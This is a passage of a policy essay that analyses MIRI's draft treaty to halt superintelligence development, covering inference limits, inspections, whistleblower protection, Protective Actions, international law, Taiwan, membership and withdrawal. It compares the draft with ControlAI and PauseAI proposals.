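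The legal gap is smaller than the practical one, because a company that told an AI system to do banned research would break Article VIII just as if it had hired people. Article VII also lets the technical body choose its own methods for checking declared chips, and MIRI wrote in its May 2026 summary that monitored sites must be able to confirm that their chips do no prohibited research. The technical body might therefore be able to monitor inference without an amendment. However, the draft does not require it to do so, and has no rule about which existing models people may run.

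*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* lists 28 measures, two of which would fill this gap. In one, automated classifiers would scan users' requests and the model's answers and flag any restricted research. AI companies already scan for other forbidden uses, such as making biological weapons, so adding another category would be easy. It would be much harder to prove to a rival government that the classifiers covered everything, or to stop users from disguising their requests. According to the paper, people object less to monitoring AI systems than to monitoring researchers, but a classifier that scans every conversation with a chatbot also monitors the chatbot's users.

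The other measure is a list of approved models, with chips that can run only those models. Officials could leave out the models that are best at AI research, or approve versions trained to refuse it. This would be less intrusive than reading conversations. But nobody can yet show reliably that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and the closest precedent, the software locks that publishers put on films and music, has a poor record.

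A sensible start would be to restrict the use of the strongest models inside the companies that made them, which have the most capable systems, the relevant data and the most skilled staff. The draft already proposes auditors for such organisations. They could check that nobody assigns a model to research on training methods, while ordinary customers kept using chatbots with little more monitoring than companies already do. This would not reach secret data centres, which the paper describes as the most difficult problem. Once AI can do research alone, a secret project needs only chips, and no longer needs the skilled people who might have revealed it.

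ControlAI's rule that no AI may improve other AIs addresses this problem more directly. It applies to what a system does, so it would cover an old model writing training code as well as a new one. Read strictly, the rule would be much more disruptive now than in 2024, when ControlAI proposed it. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic said that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. The disruption would matter less under a halt, since there would be little new training to write code for.

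MIRI has not yet revised its draft to cover inference. The version in the July 2026 conference proceedings has the same abstract as the original, which describes limits on training and research, and the May summary adds no limit on inference. The team's blog listed no new version as of 9 September 2026, though in a June paper Scher expects AI to be doing a substantial share, perhaps all, of AI research by the time an agreement takes effect. PauseAI's suggestion on runtime improvements would slow the spread of methods that make existing models more capable, but it would not restrict how people use the models they already have.

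## How violations would be detected and punished

A government that wanted to cheat would keep its chips off the register and its researchers away from the interviewers. To deal with this, Article X of the MIRI draft covers how parties gather and share evidence about one another, Article XI how they bring complaints, and Article XII what they may do to stop a forbidden project, up to bombing it.

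### Spies and informants

"National technical means" is the diplomatic term for spying from a distance with satellites, radio interception and other remote sensors. Under Article X, parties use their own means to check on one another, and promise not to interfere with each other's monitoring or deliberately hide things from it. The wording comes from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, where it mainly protected satellites.

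Scher and colleagues include "cyber" capabilities in their definition of verification methods, which creates a problem the 1972 treaty did not have. If American hacking of a Chinese data centre counts as verification, Chinese engineers who fix the security hole are arguably breaking the promise not to interfere with it. That promise covers only methods consistent with international law, but international law has few clear rules on espionage. Negotiators would have to drop the word "cyber" or list what each side must tolerate.

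The technical body would have no spies of its own. Scher and colleagues think that giving it some would be unprecedented and unnecessary, since every state has a strong motive to look for superintelligence projects. One of the body's divisions would collect whatever intelligence the parties chose to share. The IAEA works in a similar way. In 1993, based partly on other countries' satellite images, it demanded a special inspection of two sites in North Korea. North Korea refused to let the inspectors in and announced that it was leaving the NPT.

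Intelligence services usually share secrets on condition that the recipient passes them to nobody else. Scher and colleagues cite this rule as a model, but Article X also requires the technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered. Anything Britain sent it about a site in China would therefore reach the Chinese government. British officials would probably send only what they did not mind China seeing and share the rest directly with the United States.

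The same clause endangers whistleblowers, because it requires the technical body to pass everything to Washington and Beijing, with no exception for informants. Article X forbids parties to dismiss, prosecute, threaten or imprison anyone who reports a violation in good faith, or their family members and close associates. It also cancels contracts that would keep whistleblowers silent, and requires parties to offer asylum and safe travel papers. The technical body must run confidential channels and protect informants' identities. But if a technician in China told it about a hidden cluster, her description would go to her own government, which could probably work out who had written it. Negotiators could easily add an exception. Without one, she would be safer going to a foreign government, which Article X also allows.

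Scher and colleagues think states might have to amend or supplement the 1951 Refugee Convention, which protects people who fear persecution on certain grounds, to cover people who seek asylum after reporting on AI. There are precedents for taking in such people. A 1949 American law lets the CIA bring in up to a hundred defectors a year with their families, and a 1992 law offered 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union. The draft does not offer informants money. Payment might encourage more reports, but it could look like rewarding citizens for betraying their countries.

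The value of informants depends on how many people a secret project needs. If each person had a 1% chance of reporting it each year, independently of the others, somebody would expose a project of 100 people within a year with a probability of

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

For a project of ten people, the figure is about 10%. Scher and colleagues expect some of those involved to fear superintelligence, which would raise the odds. But a government would try to recruit people who don't, and it will need fewer of them as AI does more of the research.

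### Inspections at a day's notice

Under the MIRI draft, any party may ask for a challenge inspection of a suspected site, but the inspection happens only if every member of the Executive Council agrees. Scher and colleagues took the idea from the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's council vote within 12 hours to stop it. The earlier draft published by If Anyone Builds It allowed a majority of its fifteen-member council to order an inspection.

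Despite the convention's permissive rule, no member had ever requested a challenge inspection by 2025, partly because an accuser who finds nothing is embarrassed and can expect an accusation in return. Governments might be bolder under the AI agreement because the stakes would be higher, but negotiators should not assume that they would use their right to request inspections.

Once the Council orders an inspection, the host country must admit the team within 24 hours. Both the accuser and the accused must approve the inspectors, and the technical body keeps lists of acceptable people so that neither side can stall by arguing over names. The inspectors report only information relevant to the agreement.

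A day is long enough to wipe every disk in a building, and it may be long enough to remove the servers. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, so 2,000 chips come to about 32 tonnes, which a crew could load onto a few lorries. During the 24 hours, officials from another party may watch the site and search anyone who leaves, but this helps only if they are already nearby. The racks, cables and cooling equipment left behind would be suspicious but would not show what the chips had been doing.

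Each party has to accept at most 20 such inspections a year, unless the Council agrees on another number. If one suspicion in ten were correct, 20 inspections would have an 88% chance of finding at least one violation. If only one in a hundred were correct, the chance would be 18%. Suspicions about small sites will often be wrong because these sites look ordinary from outside. The limit is also the same for Luxembourg as for China, and it would make more sense if it rose with a country's size or electricity use.

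### Five days to explain

Article XI sets out a complaints procedure. A party with a concern notifies the country it suspects and copies in the Director-General and the Council. The suspected country must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for an explanation, but Scher and colleagues halved that because AI moves quickly, and they think five may still be too long.

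This table compares the deadlines with how much an undeclared site could compute after the complaint if its chips ran at half their rated 8-bit speed. The ceiling on training is 10^24 FLOP.

| Step | Deadline | 2,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | 36 hours | 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Explanation | 5 days | 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP | 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Council's decision | None | | |
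| Inspectors enter | 24 hours after the decision | At least 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP | At least 5.1 × 10^24 FLOP |

Even if the Council decided at once, the smaller site could finish a forbidden run before anyone entered, and the larger one could do so before its government had to acknowledge the complaint. Article X lets a party request an inspection without first filing a complaint and waiting for an explanation. That saves five days, but the Council has no deadline in either case. A simple improvement would be to require the suspected country to switch off the site's power while it prepares its answer, which outsiders could check with a thermal camera.

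If the Council finds a violation, it can impose extra monitoring or restrictions, make the country give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend Protective Actions. *Article XI Dispute Resolution*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, notes that parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention may take disputes to the International Court of Justice, and that the convention's council brings serious cases to the UN General Assembly and Security Council. A council on AI could do the same, though a veto could block action by the Security Council.

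### Protective Actions

Article XII allows a party to take Protective Actions when it has credible evidence that a state or anyone else is trying to develop superintelligence, or is about to. These include sabotage by hacking, seizing chips, and military strikes on AI hardware or the buildings that house it. They are a last resort, so except in an emergency a party should first try measures such as trade sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council.

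A party that takes Protective Action must publish a statement of what it is targeting, why, and what would make it stop. It may not annex territory or overthrow a government, and it must stop once the coalition certifies that the threat is gone. It must limit harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", which leaves military commanders a lot of discretion. The other parties promise not to treat a measured Protective Action as aggression or retaliate against it.

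Any single party may take the action on its own judgement, without approval in advance. The Council can recommend an action, and it reviews any action afterwards. If it finds that a strike was unnecessary or disproportionate, it can punish the attacker as it would any other violator. That finding also needs consensus, so the Council could condemn a strike by France but not one by the United States or China.

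Under the presumption in Article II, evidence of an unauthorised training run above the limits strongly supports the use of force. Hidden chips alone do not trigger that presumption, so a state that wanted to attack an undeclared data centre would still need some evidence that the chips were being used to train a large model or otherwise work towards superintelligence. Outsiders can detect a building's power use much more easily than they can learn what it computes, so a hasty government would be tempted to treat the power use as proof of what the chips were doing.

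### One warehouse in three countries

In a hypothetical case, somebody is running 2,000 unregistered H100s in a warehouse outside Johor Bahru, Malaysia. The warehouse draws about two megawatts, too little for satellites to find reliably. An electrician who worked there reports it through the technical body's anonymous channel, and Australia, which has its own suspicions, makes a formal complaint. Malaysia might reply that the building is a bitcoin mine, which would use electricity and cooling in much the same way.

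If Australia is not satisfied, it asks for an inspection. The United States and China have no reason to protect the warehouse, so they agree, and inspectors enter the next day. If they count 2,000 AI chips, Malaysia has broken Article V regardless of how the chips were used. The Council can take the chips and order closer monitoring. The Malaysian government may well not have known about the chips, and might send its own police before the inspectors arrive. The procedure suits this case well unless a Chinese or American company owns the warehouse and its government decides to shield it.

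If the warehouse is in Guizhou, in southern China, the procedure stops at the first vote. The United States complains, and China answers that the building is a military communications centre, which may be true. The United States then asks for an inspection, and China blocks it by voting against it. China can also block a finding that it broke the agreement, a call for sanctions and a recommendation of Protective Actions. The United States could block the same steps if the warehouse were in Nevada.

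The draft tries to compensate with the two countries' separate verification efforts. These are useful because American analysts could compare China's declarations, factory records for new chips and inspectors' reports from declared sites, and look for discrepancies. But if about a million existing chips remained unaccounted for, as Koopmanschap and Barten expect, 2,000 missing ones would not stand out. In his 2025 talk, Scher worried that both governments might "siphon a bit off to the side", set up secret projects and bring in a few of their best scientists, and said this would be hard to verify.

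Refusing an inspection gives something away, though how much depends on how often innocent governments refuse. Suppose the Americans think there is a 10% chance that the warehouse holds a forbidden project, and that a guilty government would refuse 95% of the time. If an innocent one would refuse half the time to protect military secrets, then after a refusal the chance is

(0.10 × 0.95) ÷ (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.50) ≈ 17%,

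which is hardly a basis for any drastic response. If innocent governments refused only one time in ten, a refusal would raise the chance to 51%. The two countries would therefore gain a lot from a habit of routinely accepting inspections, even though the draft lets them refuse.

Without such a habit, the United States could impose sanctions alone, have its inspectors withhold approval from Chinese training runs, or threaten to leave the agreement, but none of these would get the warehouse opened. Article XII would permit military force in some circumstances, but bombing China is not a realistic option.

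A better rule would give each of the two governments a fixed number of inspections on the other's territory that nobody could veto. New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year without a vote. Those inspections covered only declared sites, so a rule that also covered undeclared sites would go further than what Washington and Moscow accepted. The two governments could make it easier to accept through managed access, a Chemical Weapons Convention technique that lets the host cover sensitive equipment as long as inspectors can still answer their question. Inspectors could count AI chips, for example, without reading military documents.

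The procedure hardly applies to countries outside the agreement. The Council can ask a non-party for information, but the non-party has no deadline for answering and no duty to allow inspections. The agreement encourages parties to spy on it but doesn't require them to. They could cut off its supply of chips and chip-making machines, and then turn to sanctions. Scher suggests treating such a country as a pariah, as the Security Council has tried to do with North Korea. Countries have complied with those sanctions to a good degree, but many have broken them, and North Korea has kept building nuclear bombs.

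The evidence would also be weakest against countries outside the treaty. In a member state such as Malaysia, inspectors would count the chips before anyone considered force. In a non-member, governments would have only satellite images, intercepted communications and perhaps a defector, and they would have fewer peaceful options left. In 1998 the United States destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan with cruise missiles because it believed the factory was linked to nerve gas. Many experts and some American officials later doubted the evidence.

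### Whether international law would allow a strike

The UN Charter forbids states to use force against one another, with two main exceptions. The Security Council may authorise force against a threat to peace, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Scher and colleagues rely on Article 51 and argue that the scale and speed of the threat may require a state to use force in self-defence before an attack occurs.

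Lawyers disagree about whether a state may ever act first. Some read Article 51 strictly and hold that the attack must already have begun. Others would allow a state to forestall an imminent attack. They usually cite the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that was supplying rebels in Canada when British forces burned it in 1837. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, argued that Britain had to show a need that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". In 2002 the US government claimed a wider right to act against threats before they had fully formed, but few states accept that.

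A data centre that is training a model does not easily fit any of these readings. Nobody has attacked anyone, the owner may intend no harm, and the danger, on MIRI's account, is an accident. The closest case is probably Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor, which Israel called self-defence against a future nuclear weapon. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack. Scher and colleagues' precedents for Article XII include the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025, but not Osirak. These precedents show that powerful states sometimes carry out such attacks, which is all Scher and colleagues claim a precedent can show, but not that the attacks were lawful.

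One can defend the strike by arguing that a threat is imminent when the victim has one last chance to prevent it. The British and American governments have moved toward this view for terrorist plots. For superintelligence, though, the argument has no clear limit, because if nobody knows how much further progress would be fatal, stopping almost any large training run could be the last chance.

Another legal argument, necessity, fits an accident better. It can excuse an otherwise illegal act in the face of grave and imminent peril. The UN's International Law Commission cites an example from 1967, when the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall, outside British waters. Britain bombed the wreck to burn the oil before it reached the coast, and no government protested. But the captain had abandoned the ship, and Britain was not bombing another country's territory. The commission's rules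 also say that necessity cannot excuse a breach of the most basic norms, which include the ban on aggression.

There is a further argument for intervening against parties, which would have agreed to Article XII in advance. States have consented to intervention by treaty before. Members of the African Union, for example, gave the organisation a right to intervene in cases of genocide. Lawyers still debate whether a country can give up its protection from intervention so broadly, and there is a risk that another state will use such a right to justify a lasting occupation. A 1960 treaty allowed Britain, Greece and Turkey each to act to restore the constitutional order of Cyprus. Turkey invoked this right when it invaded in 1974 after a coup, and its troops are still there. Article XII forbids permanent occupation, which the Cyprus treaty did not explicitly do.

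Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the agreement cannot bind countries that have not consented to it. Article XII describes non-parties as acting "in violation of" the draft's other articles, but a country cannot violate articles that do not bind it. The parties also cannot make a strike on a non-party lawful by promising one another not to call it aggression, because that promise only commits them to a mild reaction.

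A promise not to retaliate could conflict with other commitments. China has had a mutual defence treaty with North Korea since 1961. If North Korea stayed outside the agreement and the United States bombed a data centre there, China would be obliged both to help North Korea and not to retaliate.

The Security Council offers a much stronger legal basis, because it can act against a threat to peace before any attack and can bind countries that never joined the agreement. The United States and China could ask for a resolution on the day the agreement takes effect. It would declare secret work on superintelligence a threat to peace and specify who may respond and how. Russia, France and Britain could each veto it, so they would probably want something in return, but negotiating would be easier before anyone had a particular target in mind.

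None of this would physically stop a frightened government. But the Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that measuring the law only by compliance misses much of its effect. It attributes the rarity of invasions today to nuclear deterrence and trade as well as the Charter, and thinks the law has shaped what even the strongest states expect of one another. If so, a treaty that extended self-defence to cover the use of force against a training run might weaken those expectations in other disputes. A country that feared a rival's biology laboratories or missile research could make a similar argument.

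### Whether the clause would prevent a war or start one

One objection to Article XII is that it makes attacks easier to start. A government that wanted to damage a rival could present its attack as a Protective Action, and other parties would have promised in advance not to retaliate. Every party would also have told Washington and Beijing, through the technical body, where its large chip clusters are. A country that feared an attack might hide its chips better, which would make the agreement harder to verify.

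MIRI replies that states which understood the danger might attack superintelligence projects whether or not a treaty mentioned force. It argues that the agreement makes war less likely by giving these states other steps to take first, such as requesting an inspection or filing a complaint. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that similar treaties usually leave the threat of force unspoken. They wanted to state it openly because they think deterrence works better when everyone knows what will happen, and because they could then set limits on the use of force, such as the public statement and the duty to stop.

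The second reason seems better than the first. A treaty that didn't mention attacks would not prevent them, and it would leave an attacker with no specific duties. But several of the limits depend on the Council, where the two strongest parties can veto any finding against themselves. The draft helps deterrence by concentrating chips in a few known places. A government that believed superintelligence would make it all-powerful might not care about sanctions, since it would expect to have won by the time they hurt, but it would care if others could destroy the project before it finished.

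MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025), by contrast, argues that deterrence may not stop every violator. It describes a plausible future in which the United States or China is fairly confident that superintelligence would kill everyone, the other has enough doubt to hesitate, and some other states and companies remain hostile to a halt. Some of these would be so attracted by the prospect of unlimited wealth and power that nobody could deter them. The paper therefore compares the coalition to wartime ones, which exist to defeat a threat rather than to discourage it. At its peak, the Second World War cost the United States more than 40% of its yearly output, and MIRI expects a halt to cost much less.

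This is hard to reconcile with the notes to Article XII, which say that the option of force should deter even those who wrongly think a reckless superintelligence would benefit them. Perhaps both can be true, since a threat might deter most governments and leave a few for the coalition to stop. But the more governments the threat fails to deter, the more often the coalition would have to carry it out. The analogy with wartime allies also has a gap, which MIRI partly concedes. Those allies knew who the enemy was, whereas here the enemy could be one of the allies, and superintelligence is less visible than a hostile army.

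Two of the air campaigns that Scher and colleagues cite also left inspectors much less able to monitor what remained, an effect the paper does not discuss. UN inspectors left Iraq just before the American and British bombing of December 1998, and Iraq did not let inspectors back for almost four years. After the strikes of June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, which could no longer verify the location of Iran's highly enriched uranium. Chips are easier to move and hide than centrifuges, so a strike on one data centre could leave the coalition knowing less about the others.

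It would be reasonable to keep Article XII but make it harder to use. Outside an emergency, the article could require an attacker to offer the target an inspection and give the Council its evidence before striking. This would take little time, since under the draft a site should open within a day. This change would have no effect between the United States and China, where a strike could lead to nuclear war. Their compliance would have to rest on the fear that the agreement would collapse and the race would start again.

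### Enforcement in the other plans

ControlAI's plans focus mainly on preventing violations within each country. In Miotti's 2023 draft treaty, states promise to build systems that could quickly detect and halt dangerous AI development, and to share information about risks. The draft leaves most of the enforcement to later talks.

*A Narrow Path* goes further by proposing a commission and tribunal. It aims for a coordinated response rather than one imposed by a single country, and the outline of its three phases mentions neither sanctions nor force. But a tribunal needs someone to enforce its judgments. In 1986, for example, the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had used force illegally against Nicaragua, but the United States ignored the ruling and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply.

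If PauseAI's proposed agency refused to approve a company's model, the police could enforce the refusal as long as the company's government supported the agency. The refusal would not stop a government that trained the model itself. PauseAI's proposal has no counterpart to Article XII, though PauseAI's own case for a global pause suggests it needs one, because a country that suspected its rivals of secretly cheating would be no more willing to hold back than one whose rivals had never paused.

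Leaving force out helps a campaign group because legislators and volunteers can support a licensing agency without having to defend air strikes, and the treaty might attract more members. But the general rules on force would still apply, and countries would still be tempted to break them. Under one of these treaties, the leaders of a member country that found a secret project would have to improvise a response within days, with no agreed standard of evidence and no promise from other countries about how they would react.

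## Joining, staying outside and leaving

Protective Actions would rarely be necessary if every country that could build superintelligence belonged to the agreement. A government deciding whether to join would want to know what membership offers, how members would treat it if it refused, and whether it could leave later. The MIRI draft answers these questions, though some of its answers might put governments off. ControlAI and PauseAI leave most of them unanswered.

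### What a member gets

The MIRI draft mainly offers members the right to use AI hardware. Under Article I, only members may own or operate AI chips or chip factories that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Scher and colleagues compare this to the nuclear system, in which countries without nuclear weapons may have reactors as long as IAEA inspectors can check them.

The NPT promises its members more than the MIRI draft does. It recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits its parties to help one another obtain the equipment. The MIRI draft's preamble mentions preserving access to the benefits of AI, but its articles on chips don't oblige any member to sell chips to another, and members don't have to share their models. A hospital in Kenya could install a hundred chips under supervision, and the American company with the best medical model could still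 refuse to let the hospital run it.

MIRI was more generous in a November 2025 post, *Would ASI development in non-party states undermine a nonproliferation agreement?* It suggested giving members access to the coalition's computing clusters for socially useful work, and having richer members help cover poorer members' costs. The draft's rules on chips and the budget contain neither promise. A similar promise seems to have helped the Montreal Protocol gain members. China and India stayed out at first, partly because replacing the banned chemicals would be expensive. In 1990 the parties created a fund to cover developing countries' costs, and both joined within two years.

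ControlAI's plan, *A Narrow Path*, calls for sharing whatever its joint laboratory, GUARD, finds safe to release. But the laboratory would be set up only in Phase 1, so countries adopting the Phase 0 bans would be relying on a promise about an institution that did not yet exist. A reviewer praised *Moratorium on the development of general AI systems* (2025), a paper from an event where participants looked for flaws in the plan, for noticing that Phase 0 gives countries little incentive to join the treaty system.

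PauseAI does not name any particular benefit of joining its proposed treaty. In the 2024 version of the proposal, it wanted every UN member to sign but set no rules for a country that refused.

### How members would treat outsiders

Article VI sets a presumption of denial for any sale of AI chips or chipmaking equipment to a non-party. Selling other advanced chips to a non-party requires the technical body's authorisation. The draft defines "advanced" as anything made with a 28-nanometre process or better, which covers the processors in nearly all modern phones and laptops. On a strict reading, a phone maker would need permission to ship to a non-party, so the technical body would probably have to issue a blanket permit for consumer goods.

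Outsiders could still rent AI chips in member countries, since inspectors would be monitoring those chips anyway. Scher and colleagues suggest that the parties could later ban this, or stop outsiders from using AI models over the internet. MIRI's post adds import bans on outsiders' AI services, so that foreign companies could not undercut members' firms by skimping on safety. Members would also have to help with reasonable measures against superintelligence projects in non-party states, or at least "not impede" those measures, as MIRI's summary puts it.

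The table compares the position of members, countries that never joined and countries that have left.

| | Member | Never joined | Has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing large chip clusters | Keeps them, with monitoring | No right to them, but no handover procedure | Must give them up or disable them |
| New AI chips | Presumption of approval | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Chipmaking equipment | Needs US and Chinese consent | Presumption of denial | Must give it up; presumption of denial |
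| Renting chips in member countries | Yes, with monitoring | Yes, unless members ban it | Yes, unless members ban it |

These rules would matter most to countries that want large data centres. A country such as Bolivia would lose little by staying out as long as its people could rent chips and use foreign chatbots. Cutting off that access too would give the country a strong reason to join, but it would punish people who pose almost no danger.

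Scher and colleagues also count as an incentive members' ability to make and own chips "without a protective response from other states", which means that joining makes a country less likely to be a target. This incentive carries a legal risk, because under the Vienna Convention a treaty is void if an unlawful threat of force made a state agree to it. Economic pressure does not have this effect, so the coalition would be wise to rely on trade restrictions when recruiting members.

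### Taiwan

Read literally, these rules would stop Taiwan from making AI chips. China claims Taiwan and would not accept it joining as a state, so Taiwan would count as a non-party. ASML could not easily sell chipmaking machines to Taiwan, and TSMC would have no right to run its most important factories. The agreement therefore needs a special arrangement for Taiwan.

Scher and colleagues would copy the arrangement Taiwan has for nuclear safeguards, which has a mixed record. Taiwan worked secretly towards a nuclear bomb while IAEA inspectors were visiting its reactors. The programme ended in 1988, after Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy director of its nuclear research institute, defected to the United States and the American government made Taiwan shut down a reactor. Taiwan gave way because it depended on the United States for its defence.

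American pressure would probably work for chips too, but China would want to check for itself. Article V makes each party responsible for chips within its jurisdiction, and China might claim that this gives it the right to inspect Taiwan's chips, because it says Taiwan is within its jurisdiction. Negotiators could borrow a solution from the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, under which nothing a country does while the treaty is in force strengthens or weakens its claim to territory. A similar clause would let Chinese inspectors enter a TSMC factory without implying that the factory was in Chinese territory.

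A more ambitious model is the World Trade Organization, which Taiwan joined in 2002 as a "separate customs territory", three weeks after China. Taiwan has the same rights as other members. Beijing might refuse to accept Taiwan as an equal member of a security agreement, but equal membership would give Taiwan a say over limits on its main industry.

Taiwan has reasons to be wary of the MIRI draft, which would let the United States and China cap annual chip production. Many Taiwanese think the world's need for their chips helps to deter a Chinese invasion, and a cap could weaken that protection as well as reduce TSMC's income. A promise by the two governments not to use the cap to move production elsewhere might help, though Taiwan would have to trust both of them to keep it.

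### Whether outsiders could defeat the halt

Critics of a halt often object that countries that stopped would fall behind those that did not. MIRI's November post concedes that a partial halt slows careful countries while reckless ones carry on, but concludes that partial membership would be workable.

Most of the countries with large numbers of AI chips depend on trade with the United States, China or both, so MIRI expects them to join, under pressure if necessary. Countries that still refused could not buy new chips. They would also struggle to make their own, because the supply chain runs through a few companies in countries that would probably be members. Even China has made slow progress in copying it. The outsiders' old chips would gradually break down or become obsolete, and any chips they rented would be under inspection.

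The ban on helping with restricted research would also apply to members' citizens and companies abroad. Paying former AI developers to do safer work would make them more expensive for a rogue state to hire. Intelligence services would look for any remaining projects, and Protective Actions would be the last resort.

The argument depends heavily on the large chip owners joining. Twenty thousand H100s cost about $600 million in 2025, which a medium-sized state could afford. At half their rated 8-bit speed, in one year they could perform

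20,000 × (9.9 × 10^14) × (3.2 × 10^7 seconds) ≈ 6 × 10^26 FLOP,

which is more than the estimate for Grok 4. Waiting for the chips to wear out would not help much. If 5% of them failed each year, about 60% would still work after ten years. They would also become obsolete slowly if members stopped designing better ones, and the country that owned them could go on improving its algorithms.

MIRI is probably right that most such countries would join, because the United States already influences who gets large numbers of chips. In November 2025, for example, it approved sales of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips each to one company in Saudi Arabia and one in the United Arab Emirates. Both countries rely on American military support and would find it hard to refuse to join. Countries that are already under American sanctions and have obtained chips in other ways, such as Russia, would be harder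 to persuade, and China's influence would matter more there.

MIRI's case is stronger for countries with few chips. A hundred H100s could perform about 3 × 10^24 FLOP in a year. To match a run the size of Grok 4's, a country with that many would need algorithms about 160 times as efficient, which would take four and a half years if efficiency tripled annually. A small group working alone would probably take longer, and by then it would only have matched a model that members are still allowed to use. MIRI's estimate that a poorly equipped country would need many years to cancel out the coalition's advantage therefore seems reasonable.

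However, a country with few chips could still host researchers, since many new algorithms come from experiments on fewer than eight chips. MIRI wants such researchers to know that they risk arrest even if they move to a non-party state, as people doing illegal nuclear research do. The nuclear record is not encouraging. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist working in the Netherlands, took home designs for centrifuges that enrich uranium, though such designs are much harder to carry across a border than an algorithm. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict on a technicality. Pakistan, which never joined the NPT, protected him and built the bomb.

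MIRI would like membership to be at least as wide as that of the NPT, which has 191 parties. But the number of members is a poor measure of success, since three of the few countries that never joined the NPT built nuclear weapons. A halt with 150 members that included every country with a large chip stockpile would be safer than one with 190 members that left out two of those countries.

### Leaving

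Under Article XV of the MIRI draft, a country that wants to leave must give a year's notice. During that year it must let the technical body and the Executive Council's members ensure that it cannot develop dangerous AI after leaving. It must either move all its covered chip clusters and chipmaking machinery abroad, to parties the Council approves, or make them permanently unusable. After leaving, it can still be subject to Protective Actions if it works towards superintelligence.

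Scher and colleagues say these conditions go beyond those in any earlier withdrawal clause they could readily find. They fear that one country's departure could lead others to leave.

North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT shows what can happen without such conditions. The treaty requires only three months' notice and an explanation, and a country that leaves does not have to hand anything back. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended it one day before it took effect. In January 2003 it ended the suspension and claimed that its withdrawal would take effect the next day. It had already expelled the inspectors, and it then extracted plutonium from used reactor fuel. The Security Council did not impose sanctions until 2006, the year of North Korea's first nuclear test.

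Article XV would have made North Korea's duties clearer. It would have had to surrender its reactor and fuel during the notice period, and other countries could have treated a refusal as a violation. But other countries would still have had to enforce those duties. In 1994 the United States considered bombing the reactor but held back, largely because it feared a war that would devastate South Korea. Article XV might work well against a weak country without powerful allies, but if the country could hit back, the remaining members would face the same choice the United States faced in 1994.

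A country that follows the rules can leave the institutions, but it cannot regain the freedom it had before it joined. South Korea earns about a fifth of its export income from semiconductors, mostly made with processes more advanced than 28 nanometres. On a plain reading of Article XV, it would have to dismantle much of that industry to leave, which is hardly a free choice. But it is hard to see how the agreement could allow easier terms, because a country that left with its data centres intact could start training a forbidden model the next day.

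These withdrawal terms could discourage countries from joining. A country that never joined would keep its old chips unless somebody took them away, but one that joined and then left would have to surrender them. A cautious government might therefore prefer to wait. Negotiators could make joining less risky by letting a departing country keep legal ownership of its chips, move them to a monitored site abroad and keep earning rent from them. They could also offer to buy the chips at a fair price. One of the drafters told a reader that he had little confidence in the specific withdrawal terms, so the team would probably be open to such changes.

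Scher and colleagues also mention tougher options. The United States and China could each install switches in the other's chip clusters that would shut them down permanently. New chips could need regular permission from several countries to keep working, or members could put important data centres in third countries that could confiscate them. Permission that expires seems the best of these, because a country that left would gradually lose the use of its chips without anyone having to attack it. A permanent shutdown switch would be dangerous in an unrelated crisis, such as one over Taiwan, and hackers would try to take control of it.

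A treaty that did not mention withdrawal might be harder to leave than one with generous terms. Under the Vienna Convention, a country generally cannot leave such a treaty unless the parties meant to allow it or the treaty's nature implies a right to leave. In 1997 North Korea tried to withdraw from the main UN treaty on civil and political rights, which has no exit clause, and the UN said it could not. PauseAI's proposal does not mention withdrawal, so its supporters would need to decide whether they want this result. The rule would do little to stop a government that was willing to ignore it.

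### Countries without frontier AI

Countries such as Brazil and Canada have good reasons to want a halt. They are unlikely to win a race to superintelligence, and they would suffer with everyone else if it went badly. A halt would also stop the leading countries from pulling further ahead of them.

But a halt would also fix the existing gap between countries in place. The strongest models, nearly all American or Chinese, would remain in use, and a Brazilian company could not legally train its own model to match them. To offer a bargain comparable to the NPT's promise of disarmament, a treaty could require owners of the strongest existing models to license them to every member on reasonable terms. This would add little danger, since the models would already be in wide use, and it would give smaller countries something they could not get by staying out.

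The United States and China would pay the coalition's regular budget, but every member would have to pay for officials to search for chips and keep track of researchers. MIRI expects small countries to hesitate because these costs are large for their economies. It hopes the founding members will do much of the expensive groundwork, which would make it cheaper to join later but also give small countries a reason to wait.

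A deadline for joining might counteract this. MIRI's comparison with wartime alliances includes the Allies of the Second World War. Turkey and Egypt declared war on Germany only in February 1945, after the main Allies had made this a condition for an invitation to the conference that founded the UN. The coalition could similarly reserve some privilege, such as a vote on technical rules, for countries that joined in the first year or two.

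Middle powers could also act before the United States and China do. In a post on the forum LessWrong, eva b proposes that they form a coalition to deter anyone, including the superpowers, from developing superintelligence. Its members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members, and imports of AI services from them. The coalition would use this pressure to get other countries to join a verification system such as the one in Articles IV to IX of the MIRI draft.

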